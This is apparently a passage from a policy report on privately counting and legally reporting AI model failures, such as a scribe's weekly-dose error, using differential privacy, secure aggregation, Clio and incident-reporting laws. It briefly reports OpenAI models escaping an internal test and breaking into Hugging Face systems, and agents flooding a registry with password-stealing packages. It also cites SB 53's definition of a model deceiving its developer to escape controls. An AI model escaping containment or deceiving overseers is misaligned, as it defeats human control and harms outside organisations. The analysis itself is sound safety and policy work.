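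Once the developer has a repair, the hospitals can run the old and new versions on the same transcripts. A drop from 2 errors to 0 at one hospital would not confirm that the repair worked, because even an unrepaired model would make no errors in about one in seven sets of 2,000 notes. If the total across forty hospitals fell from 80 to 20, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the developer would know that the repair had helped but left a quarter of the errors.

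## Can failures be counted without anyone reading the cases?

Forty hospitals can add up their weekly-dose errors without revealing any one hospital's number. They can also add random noise to hide whether a particular patient is in the total. Where they add the noise determines whether the pattern of 80 errors is still visible. Neither method detects errors, so a pharmacist or a program at each hospital has to recognise them first.

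### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of several parties' numbers without revealing any individual number. Suppose three hospitals have found 2, 0 and 5 errors. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, which one hospital adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own.

| Hospital | Errors | Random numbers | Number sent |
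|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +37 (with B), +12 (with C) | 51 |
| B | 0 | −37 (with A), +54 (with C) | 17 |
| C | 5 | −12 (with A), −54 (with B) | −61 |
| Total | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The coordinator sees only 51, 17 and −61, which add up to 7 because the random numbers cancel. Real systems use much larger random numbers, so the coordinator can't infer anything about a hospital's count from the number it sends.

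If hospitals A and C compared their counts, they could work out B's by subtraction. With forty hospitals, 39 would have to collude to do this. A computer failure is more likely, and if one hospital drops out halfway, the random numbers don't cancel. Older protocols required every device to stay online for several rounds of messages. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google protocol in which each device sends its data in a single message, which matters more for millions of phones than for forty hospital servers.

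An exact total can still reveal information about an individual patient. If the total rises from 7 to 8 on a day when only one patient on a weekly drug visited any of the three hospitals, anyone who knows about the visit learns that the patient's note contained the error.

### Differential privacy

The limit that differential privacy places on one person's influence has an exact definition. Let M be the procedure that publishes the count, D the full set of records, and D′ the same records without one patient. M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results,

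Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε protects more. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely with the patient's record as without it.

If a neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's note contained the error, seeing a count published at ε = 1 could make them at most 73% sure. At ε = 0.1 the limit would be about 52%, and at ε = 5 it would be 99%, which is hardly any protection.

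The protection weakens each time someone publishes another result from the same records. Knop and Liu (2025) explain in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that two analyses at ε each add up to 2ε. If the hospitals published a running total every month for a year at ε = 1, a patient from January would be in all twelve totals, so their guarantee would be only ε = 12. To keep the whole year within ε = 1, the hospitals could add twelve times as much noise to each total.

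### Three places to add the noise

The hospitals could add noise to the total, to each hospital's count or to each note. The calculations below use ε = 1 and assume that each patient changes the count by at most one.

In the first arrangement, the hospitals send exact counts to a body they all trust, such as a patient safety organisation. It sums the counts and adds to the total one random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, whose density at x is e^(−|x|/b) / 2b. Adding or removing a patient shifts the exact total by at most one, which changes the density of the noisy total at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b). Setting b = 1 therefore gives ε = 1. The noise then has a variance of 2b² = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.4.

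If the hospitals trust nobody with their exact counts, each can add its own Laplace noise before sending its number. The variances add up to 40 × 2 = 80, so the standard deviation of the total is √80, about 9.

The most cautious method, called randomised response, adds randomness to each note's result before any information leaves the hospital. A program marks each note "error" or "no error", then reports that mark with probability 73% and the opposite mark with probability 27%. The ratio of the two probabilities is 2.7, which again gives ε = 1.

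If none of the 80,000 notes contained the error, the developer would expect 21,515 reports of "error", all false. With 80 real errors it would expect 21,552, only 37 more. But the number of reports varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(80,000 × 0.73 × 0.27), or about 125. To estimate the number of real errors, the developer subtracts 21,515 from the number of reports and divides by 0.46, the difference between the two probabilities. The 37 extra reports then give an estimate of 80 errors, with a standard deviation of 271.

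| Where the hospitals add noise | Who sees a hospital's exact count | Standard deviation of the total | Likely published total (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the total | The trusted counter | 1.4 | 77 to 83 |
| To each hospital's count | Only that hospital | 9 | 62 to 98 |
| To each note | Only that hospital | 271 | −450 to 610 |

People writing the same notes would make about 40 such errors. If noise is added to each hospital's count, the model's 80 errors still stand out, because the noise and ordinary chance together have a standard deviation of about 11. The developer could not tell whether the error existed if noise were added to each note instead.

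Randomising each note is therefore a poor way to count rare failures. The combined noise from randomising each note grows with the square root of the number of notes, whereas noise added once to the total stays the same size. An error in 5% of notes would produce 4,000 cases and be easy to see above noise of 271. The hospitals would need about 15 million notes for an error in 0.1% of them to stand four standard deviations above the noise.

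Hospitals can get the low noise of the first arrangement without a trusted counter. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which each participant adds a small share of the noise and secure aggregation combines the results. Each of the forty hospitals would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the noise in the total would again have a standard deviation of 1.4. The hospitals would have to trust one another to some extent, because those that colluded could subtract their own shares of the noise and weaken the protection.

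With secure aggregation, the developer sees only the total, which would hide the hospital whose unusual template caused 40 errors. If each hospital had published its own count with noise of 1.4, the 40 would be obvious. But differential privacy for patients doesn't protect a hospital's reputation, so a hospital that fears embarrassment or a lawsuit will prefer secure aggregation.

### When one client has 300 documents

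The assumption that each person changes the count by at most one often fails. The law firm in the earlier example used a model to summarise 300 supply contracts for one client. To hide whether that client was in a count of misread contracts, the firm would have to add enough noise to mask a change of up to 300. That noise would have a standard deviation of about 424, which would obscure almost any realistic count.

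The usual remedy is to cap each person's contribution. If the firm counted at most five misread contracts per client, the standard deviation would fall to about 7, but a client with 20 misread contracts would add only five to the total. Cheu and colleagues note that setting the cap too low biases the result, while setting it too high adds unnecessary noise. Google's system can choose the cap automatically from a sample of the data, aiming for a level that about 83% of contributions don't exceed.

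### Clio and Anthropic Insights

All these calculations start from a category that somebody has defined. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in conversations that nobody had thought to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it worked at the time:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Ordinary code records simpler facts, such as the number of messages.
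2. A program converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details. A model then checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.
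5. The system arranges the clusters from broad to narrow, and analysts browse them on a map.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the known categories with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private data in the final clusters. But Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviours, and that differential privacy is hard to apply to the detailed descriptions it produces.

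The published results covered only individual users, not business customers. A separate version of the system for safety investigations also ran on some API traffic, but not on traffic from trusted organisations with zero data retention. This version had no minimum cluster sizes, and authorised staff could link its results to individual accounts.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In a 2026 pilot, research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) states that the pilot included no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers.

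The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, does cover business use. Anthropic first analysed a large part of its API traffic for the series in September 2025. In January 2026, it described this traffic as "mostly capturing uses by businesses" and asked Claude to judge from the transcripts how successful Claude's work had been. By June, Anthropic was sampling conversations every day. The API data cover only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, so they would exclude a scribe that uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock.

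The June report mainly classifies what people use Claude for and what it produces. Judging success from the transcript may also miss errors in a scribe's notes, because the transcript doesn't include the doctor's corrections.

### Would such a system find the weekly-dose error?

An open-ended search would probably put all 80,000 notes in a cluster called something like "draft clinical notes". The 80 faulty notes would not form their own cluster, because they concern the same task as the others. If all forty hospitals bought their scribe from one vendor, their traffic might count as a single account, and the system could then discard the whole cluster.

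A specific question, such as "Does the note give a different dosing frequency from the conversation?", would work better. Anthropic Insights can tally multiple-choice answers, and Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. It warns that the sizes of open-ended clusters vary from run to run and cannot support strong claims about how often harm occurs.

The question must also allow the answer "no problem". When researchers ask Claude to name a fault in every conversation, it finds one, however small, so the results overstate how often things go wrong. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* acknowledges that such mistakes are hard to detect because nobody can read the conversations. The outside researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading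 categories on Claude traffic.

Hospitals could test the question more reliably, because their staff are allowed to read the notes. They would also need to check what the model flags, because false alarms at the 1% rate assumed earlier would distort the count far more than the noise from forty hospitals.

### How private are the summaries?

Clio's design assumes that its several imperfect safeguards, applied in sequence, are unlikely to fail together. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this on a local copy of the system, using invented medical conversations mixed with real public ones. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data, extracted the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The success rate fell as the number of conversations grew.

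Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult on its live system. An outsider would not know the sampling period in advance, and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks on the clusters from the pilot and could not identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the details of a study beforehand.

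The experiment gives hospitals a good reason to prefer a noisy count to a written summary. A count has no free text that could include a patient's history, and its privacy guarantee doesn't depend on a model following instructions.

Google has tried to give written summaries a similar guarantee. Its research system, Urania, groups conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to the keyword counts, and picks out keywords that many conversations share. A model then writes the summary from those keywords alone. Knop and Liu report that an attempt to tell whether a particular conversation was in the data scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified imitation of Clio, where 0.5 is guessing. Stronger privacy produced fewer and vaguer topics, so a rare dosing error would be among the first things to disappear. *Urania* (2025) used public collections of chatbot conversations,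 not confidential business traffic.

### Google's and Apple's counts

Google already uses a system that could check notes in roughly the way the hospitals need. Its Recorder app for Pixel phones transcribes and summarises speech. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, explain how Google learns what people record:

1. Phones whose owners have opted in encrypt some transcripts and send them to Google's servers.
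2. Sealed hardware, the trusted execution environment described earlier, decrypts each transcript. It releases the key only to software that the phone has approved in advance.
3. A small language model inside the hardware assigns each transcript to a category, such as a business meeting or a reminder.
4. The system adds up the categories and releases only totals with noise, at ε = 1 in the published example.

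Outsiders can inspect the code and verify that Google runs it. Even a question designed to single out one person would produce only a noisy total. The main weakness is the hardware, because researchers regularly find indirect ways to extract information from it, such as timing a program. Google's 2026 system therefore adds secure aggregation, which keeps individual values hidden even inside the hardware.

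Lagzdin and Ramage say that the model in the sealed hardware can also grade the app's summaries for accuracy. A scribe vendor could use the same design to compare each transcript with its note and publish only the number of mismatches. According to slides published by USENIX, Google's production runs handle up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch with a small model. A year's 80,000 notes might therefore fit in one run. But a small model might be too inaccurate for the task, and consultations are often long.

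Apple randomises answers on the device, much like the notes in the third arrangement above. To learn what people ask its custom emoji feature to draw, it polls phones for a particular phrase, and some phones send random answers. Hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can discover it. This method suits a company that has a huge number of users and wants to know what is popular, but it would hide the weekly-dose error.

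| System | Traffic it covers | Does it include confidential business use? |
|---|---|---|
| Clio, published results (2024) | Claude.ai Free and Pro | No |
| Anthropic Insights pilot (2026) | Claude.ai and Claude Code on individual plans | No business accounts |
| Anthropic Economic Index (2026) | Claude's apps and direct API traffic | Some, through the API |
| Google's Recorder analysis | Transcripts from Pixel users who opt in | Only if such a user records it |
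| Google's Urania | Public collections of conversations | No |
| Apple's emoji analysis | Devices whose owners opt in | Not as a separate category |

Of these systems, only the Economic Index deliberately studies business traffic, and it doesn't count wrong answers. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work with confidential business traffic, but they look for misuse. Contracts may partly explain why none of them counts wrong answers in business traffic. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that privacy commitments to enterprise customers may block information sharing.

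### From a count to a case

A developer who learns of 80 errors in 80,000 notes knows a problem exists but can't reproduce it. Breaking the count down would help, but small groups are the hardest to count privately. The earlier breakdown by number of drugs gave counts of 4, 16 and 60, with the most errors in the longest lists. If each hospital added noise to each of its three counts, each combined count would have a standard deviation of about 9. The 60 would still stand out, but the 4 could easily come out as zero or less. A system with minimum group sizes might not publish the group of 4. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after the Imperial College team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

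The 60 would still be enough for an engineer to start with. The developer could ask hospitals for a case with nine or more drugs. If the hospitals had published separate noisy counts, the developer could approach the one with 40 errors first. If they had used secure aggregation, the developer could publish the average of two errors per hospital and ask any hospital with many more to come forward. Each hospital knows its own count, so one with many more errors would know the request applied to it, though it might prefer to stay quiet.

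The developer might even approximate a real case without receiving one. To make its test data for email summaries more realistic, Apple sends phones numerical representations of invented emails. Each phone selects the one closest to its owner's recent messages, and Apple learns only which ones the phones select most often. A developer could similarly send hospitals fifty invented consultations and ask which most resembles each of their failures, using secure aggregation to hide individual answers. The consultation chosen most often might not trigger the error, but an engineer could check that afternoon by running it 200 times.

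## Which failures must be reported by law, and does the developer hear of them?

US and EU laws mainly require reports of deaths, serious injuries and large-scale disasters. The reports usually go to a regulator or to the company that sold the product. If that company built the product on another company's model, these laws do not require it to tell the model's developer.

Where a reporting duty exists, it does remove one obstacle, because HIPAA allows disclosures that another law requires.

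### Medical devices in the United States

FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists different duties for hospitals and manufacturers.

| Who reports | What happened | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death that may be related to a device | The FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury that may be related to a device | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
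| Hospital | A malfunction that caused neither | Nobody, though the hospital may tell the FDA | None |
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | The FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |

A hospital must report a serious injury once it has information "from any source" that reasonably suggests the device may have contributed, even if it hasn't established the cause, according to the regulation's text on LegalFix. Physicians' offices are exempt, so a rheumatologist in private practice who prescribes methotrexate would have no duty to report even a death.

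Manufacturers must report dangerous malfunctions, but hospitals don't have to tell manufacturers about them. If a hospital does, even by phone, the manufacturer must evaluate the complaint, because any written, electronic or oral allegation that a device is deficient counts as one. The manufacturer may then contact the model's developer, since it probably can't repair the model itself, but the reporting rules don't require it to.

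These rules don't apply to the many hospital AI tools that are not medical devices, such as general chatbots, billing software and most scribes that only draft notes.

### What the FDA's device reports contain

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied 823 AI devices and found 943 reports about them from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. This doesn't necessarily mean they are worse than the others, because their makers may report more diligently and MAUDE doesn't record how much each device is used.

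The reports often lack basic facts. All 943 lacked the event's location, 32% lacked its date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. Among device reports in general, about 22% lacked the date and 13% lacked the occupation. Manufacturers sometimes tried and failed to find out more, for example because a user would not help with troubleshooting.

The categories can also be misleading. Babic and colleagues found two reports classed as deaths. In one, the family said the device was not involved, and in the other, nothing indicated that it was. In another case, a patient was wrongly cleared after a heart scan analysis and later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

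A device can be unsafe even if few reports mention it. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and the safety notices on 18 European regulators' websites for 903 AI devices. They found nothing on 826 of the devices, but 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled were among those 826. They searched by company and product name, so they may have missed some reports. But a developer who watched only these sources would probably have had no warning of about half the recalls.

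More recent reports also leave the cause unclear. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) cites a count of at least 1,401 reports on AI devices between 2021 and October 2025. Some concern TruDi, a navigation system for surgeons. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, two patients who had strokes are suing over TruDi, and its owner replied that the reports show only that "a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. An earlier analysis of 266 MAUDE events, described in Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, found that problems with how people used AI devices were more likely to harm patients than algorithm errors were.

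A developer would also struggle to find its own model in these databases. Ren and colleagues used an international coding scheme that puts AI and ordinary software faults in the same top-level category. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* says that reports were screened manually, partly because the standard device names include no codes for AI. Language models are probably rare in this data, since 692 of the 903 devices were for radiology.

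Some faults never qualify for a report. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients when only 30 are ill. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, but the device is badly calibrated. The fading risk scores in Bern were a similar fault, which researchers found only by comparing many patients. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also send the FDA quarterly updates on performance and on changes in how hospitals use a device.

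### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

For "high-risk" systems only, the EU's AI Act will require deployers to tell the "provider" about some problems before anyone suffers harm. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. For a hospital scribe, that is usually the application vendor.

Under Article 26(5), a hospital must monitor a high-risk system and inform the provider of relevant findings. If the hospital has reason to think the system endangers people even when staff follow the instructions, it must also tell the national authority and stop using the system. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

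The requirement to stop using a dangerous system may discourage candid reporting. A hospital that depends on its AI scribe has a reason to treat two wrong notes as routine feedback rather than evidence of danger.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs in use, including data from deployers. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone has died. The deadline is two days for certain incidents, such as those that disrupt critical infrastructure. Medical device manufacturers instead report injuries under the EU's device rules, and the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

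Neither article requires the provider to notify the underlying model's developer. The Act requires developers to give vendors technical documentation about their models, but it does not require vendors to report failures to developers.

The reporting link to the developer is missing only when the developer and the provider are different companies. A developer that sells its own high-risk product is also the provider, so hospitals must report to it directly. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), under a 2026 amendment such a developer would send its serious-incident reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models.

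Few of the tools discussed so far would count as high-risk. A scribe qualifies only if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. The Act's list includes software that evaluates people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026), but not software that screens a bank's transactions for money laundering or summarizes contracts for a law firm.

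The same amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026. They will apply to systems on the list from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Listed systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

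The status of Articles 72 and 73 is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists their monitoring and incident-reporting duties as in force since 2 August 2026. But the duties cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, so the two articles probably have little practical effect until those rules do.

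### The developer's own duty in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act already separately requires developers of the most capable general models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act borrows its definition of a serious incident from the rules for finished systems. The definition covers events that "directly or indirectly" lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health. Read literally, this includes the death of a patient who took methotrexate every day because of a model's error.

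Developers who sign a voluntary Code of Practice agree to report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to health within 15. They also agree to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to tell vendors and users about any direct reporting channels. The Code doesn't clearly require a developer to create such a channel, and it cannot oblige a hospital or vendor to use one.

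The developer's duty to report therefore depends on information that nobody is required to give the developer. After a death, a hospital may tell its vendor, and the vendor may tell a national authority, while the developer remains unaware and has nothing to report.

The best-known report under these rules concerned an event that the developer itself could observe. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. LawAI points out that OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with packages, some designed to steal passwords. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the definition may be part of the reason.

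It is also unclear whether developers must report near misses. LawAI argues that a developer should report one if it indicates a material increase in the large-scale risks the Code addresses, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons. A pharmacist's correction of one prescription would not meet that test.

### Banks and DORA

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks in the EU to report major technology incidents to their financial supervisor. A bank must send the first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours, and a final report, which includes the cause, is due within a month.

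Whether an incident is major depends on factors such as the number of customers affected, the length of any disruption and the cost. DORA also defines an incident as something that compromises the security of the bank's systems. An outage at a model's cloud host could qualify. A model that wrongly closes a money-laundering alert doesn't compromise the systems' security in this sense, so the bank would probably not have to report it.

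Under an unusual DORA rule, if minor incidents with the same apparent cause happen at least twice in six months, the bank must add them together and check whether they amount to a major one. Such counting would help to find a systemic weakness, but each bank counts only its own incidents, so the rule would miss a weakness that caused one incident at each of forty banks.

A bank's contract with a technology supplier must require the supplier to help when an incident involves the supplier's service, so the bank can demand an explanation. The model's developer would become involved only if it supplied the bank directly or the supplier asked for its help.

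### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of frontier models, which both laws define as general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Hospitals, banks and law firms have no reporting duties under either law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

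- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading human control. If the weekly-dose error killed 60 patients at 40 hospitals, it would not qualify, because the deaths would be separate incidents and the model would have done none of these things.

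A California developer has 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a report within 72 hours to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and each state will publish only anonymised summaries.

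When a developer releases a new frontier model, both laws also require it to publish a way for people to contact it. A doctor could use this to report a wrong dose without sending the patient's transcript, but neither law requires the developer to answer.

LawAI criticises SB 53 for setting its thresholds too high and requiring too little detail. A report only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The state may share reports with the federal government and some state bodies, but not with other developers whose models may have the same fault.

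### The weekly-dose error under each law

The table compares a near miss, in which a pharmacist catches the error, with a case in which the patient takes methotrexate every day and becomes seriously ill or dies.

| Law | Near miss | Serious injury or death | Does the model's developer hear of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules, if the scribe is not a device | No duty | No duty | No |
| US device rules, if the scribe is a device | The hospital has no duty; the manufacturer probably must report if it learns of the error | The hospital tells the manufacturer and, after a death, the FDA | Only if the manufacturer tells it |
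| EU AI Act, if the scribe is not high-risk | No duty | No duty | No |
| EU AI Act, if the scribe is high-risk (generally from August 2028) | The hospital informs the vendor if relevant, and the authority if it sees a danger | The hospital informs the vendor and the authority | Only if one of them tells it |
| EU AI Act, rules for general models | Probably no duty | The developer reports to the AI Office | It must already know |
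| DORA | Does not cover hospitals | Does not cover hospitals | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No duty | No duty | No |

Even full compliance would produce very few reports. Suppose the scribe is regulated as a medical device in the US, and doctors and pharmacists catch 76 of the year's 80 errors. The other four patients take the drug daily, and one becomes seriously ill. The forty hospitals together would have to send the manufacturer only one report. The manufacturer could not calculate an error rate, would not learn of the other 79 errors, and could easily attribute the injury to a doctor's failure to read the note.

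The hospital might not send that one report either, because its staff may not connect the illness with the scribe. Patient safety privilege would not excuse the hospital from filing a mandatory report, but the hospital could leave out its confidential analysis of the cause.

In the bank and law firm examples, the developer would receive no report. The bank must keep its suspicious activity report secret, and none of these laws covers a misread contract.

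### GovAI's criticism and recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, argues that current laws do not reliably ensure that anyone reports, independently investigates or learns from serious AI incidents. Its main example is the Hugging Face breach, which California officials said did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The EU was notified, but its rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with one another.

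The brief makes seven recommendations. They are about frontier developers' own incidents, so some would do little for an ordinary error in confidential work.

| Recommendation | Likely effect on the weekly-dose error |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Useful only if the law also covered ordinary injuries; under the state laws, a near miss would mean a narrowly avoided catastrophe |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | None, because the error happens at hospitals |
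| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | Possible after a death, if one death counted as serious enough |
| Make it easier to attribute an agent's actions | Little for a scribe, but a bank could more easily find out whose agent had entered its systems |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Could save evidence that developers now delete, but might conflict with zero data retention |
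| Pilot legal protection for early, candid reports | Would protect developers; hospitals would need similar protection |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share lessons | Substantial, once the developer knows about the error |

The last recommendation would fill a gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others have agreed to share information about frontier AI, but only about security flaws, threats to their models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). If one developer found out why its model confused weekly and daily doses, it would have no reason under the agreement to warn the others.

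LawAI's proposed amendments to SB 53 would come closer to covering the error. They would require a developer to report near misses and any other incident that the developer believes "bears materially on public safety, public health, or national security". A dosing error at forty hospitals could reasonably meet that standard. But the developer couldn't form that belief without knowing about the 80 cases, and neither set of proposals would require a hospital or vendor to tell it about them.

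## Do voluntary incident databases carry the missing information?

Voluntary databases carry very little of the missing information. The public ones rely mostly on news stories, so a failure inside a hospital, bank or law firm usually appears only after a scandal or a lawsuit. Health care also has confidential channels that would accept a report of the weekly-dose error today. These channels pass their findings to hospitals, manufacturers and regulators, but not necessarily to the model's developer.

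### Databases built from the news

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a public collection whose editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. The editors added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Many were older events that the database had missed. Atherton had been searching news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe, so the new entries partly reflect where an editor looked rather than how often AI failed.

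The OECD's monitor is much larger, with about 14,857 incidents and hazards in May 2026, but it builds its entries from news articles. A chart on its website shows incidents falling as a share of all AI news. That share depends on what journalists choose to cover, so it cannot replace a count of uses, such as the number of notes an AI scribe has drafted.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that most entries in voluntary incident databases are news events, often about misuse. For example, an entry on the New Orleans police's use of banned facial recognition software describes what the police did, and an engineer could not use it to find a fault in the software. The databases also overlap. The MIT AI Risk Repository, for instance, adds its own labels to incidents from the AI Incident Database, so an event that appears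 in both is not two independent reports.

The weekly-dose error would probably reach these databases through the press only if a patient was harmed, learned that an AI system had drafted the note, and sued or talked to a journalist. The entry would describe one of the 80 errors. It might name the hospital and the scribe, but the journalist could not easily find out which model had written "daily".

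A hospital could submit its own report of the error. Because the entry would be public, sending a made-up consultation would be safest, but the database's editors would then have no news story or patient record to check it against.

### Invented citations in court

Law is unusual because one kind of AI failure regularly becomes public. When a lawyer files a brief with invented citations, the opposing side has a strong reason to check them, and the judge may describe the mistake in a published decision.

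Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, collects these decisions in a public database. It held several hundred cases by late 2025, when he was adding several a day. Each entry has a field for the AI tool, but courts often don't find out which tool the lawyer used, and they rarely have a reason to ask about the model version.

The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, that lawyers corrected before filing, or that a judge ignored. It also does not count the briefs that lawyers wrote with AI, so a developer cannot calculate an error rate from it.

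More importantly for developers, the database contains almost nothing about confidential legal work. The law firm in the earlier example would not appear in it, because the firm's model misread a real contract and no court was involved. Developers have known about invented citations since at least 2023, and thousands more examples would not show them that a model overlooks definitions forty pages away.

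### What banks share

Banks have long shared information about problems, mainly attacks and losses. FS-ISAC, a membership body for financial firms, collects reports of cyberattacks, fraud and software weaknesses. A bank could use it to warn others that criminals were manipulating a customer-service chatbot. But FS-ISAC was not set up to track errors that no attacker caused, such as a model misreading an account history.

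ORX, an association of banks and insurers, comes closer to carrying the missing information. Its members exchange anonymised records of losses from failed processes, systems and human error, traditionally those of €20,000 or more. The wrongly cleared money-laundering alert would not have qualified when the reviewer found it, because the bank had lost no money. If a regulator later fined the bank, the fine might appear as a compliance loss, years after the developer had replaced the model. Members collect this data to understand their own risks rather than to inform their suppliers.

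### Health care's confidential channels

Since 1972, ECRI has run the Problem Reporting Network, a free, confidential channel for reporting problems with medical devices and technology. In August 2026 it explicitly extended the network to AI. Health-care staff can report incorrect outputs and unsafe behaviour in clinical or operational tools, including errors caught before they reached a patient. The network accepts reports about AI scribes even if they aren't medical devices, so a pharmacist could report the weekly-dose error as a near miss.

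ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI sends hazard reports to manufacturers, health-care providers and regulators. For an AI scribe, the manufacturer would most naturally be the application vendor, not the model's developer.

ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in November that the network had begun to receive AI reports, but Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) doesn't give the number of reports. He also announced a contract with the FDA to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use over time. ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value. The contract is for AI-enabled devices, so it may not help with scribes that only draft notes.

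ECRI also runs a patient safety organisation (PSO) with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices. The PSO has gathered more than 8 million reports of safety events of all kinds. Some of these events may have involved AI without the reporter mentioning it. For example, a pharmacist who catches a daily methotrexate dose suggested by an AI tool may report only a prescribing error.

The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance of 17 September 2025 recommends blinded reports to an independent body. According to the National Law Review, it was the first formal framework on AI from a US accrediting body. Under the guidance, hospitals should treat near misses, biased outputs and sharp drops in performance after an update as they would other patient safety events. It favors existing channels over new ones and presents voluntary reporting partly as a way to avoid regulation that could slow innovation.

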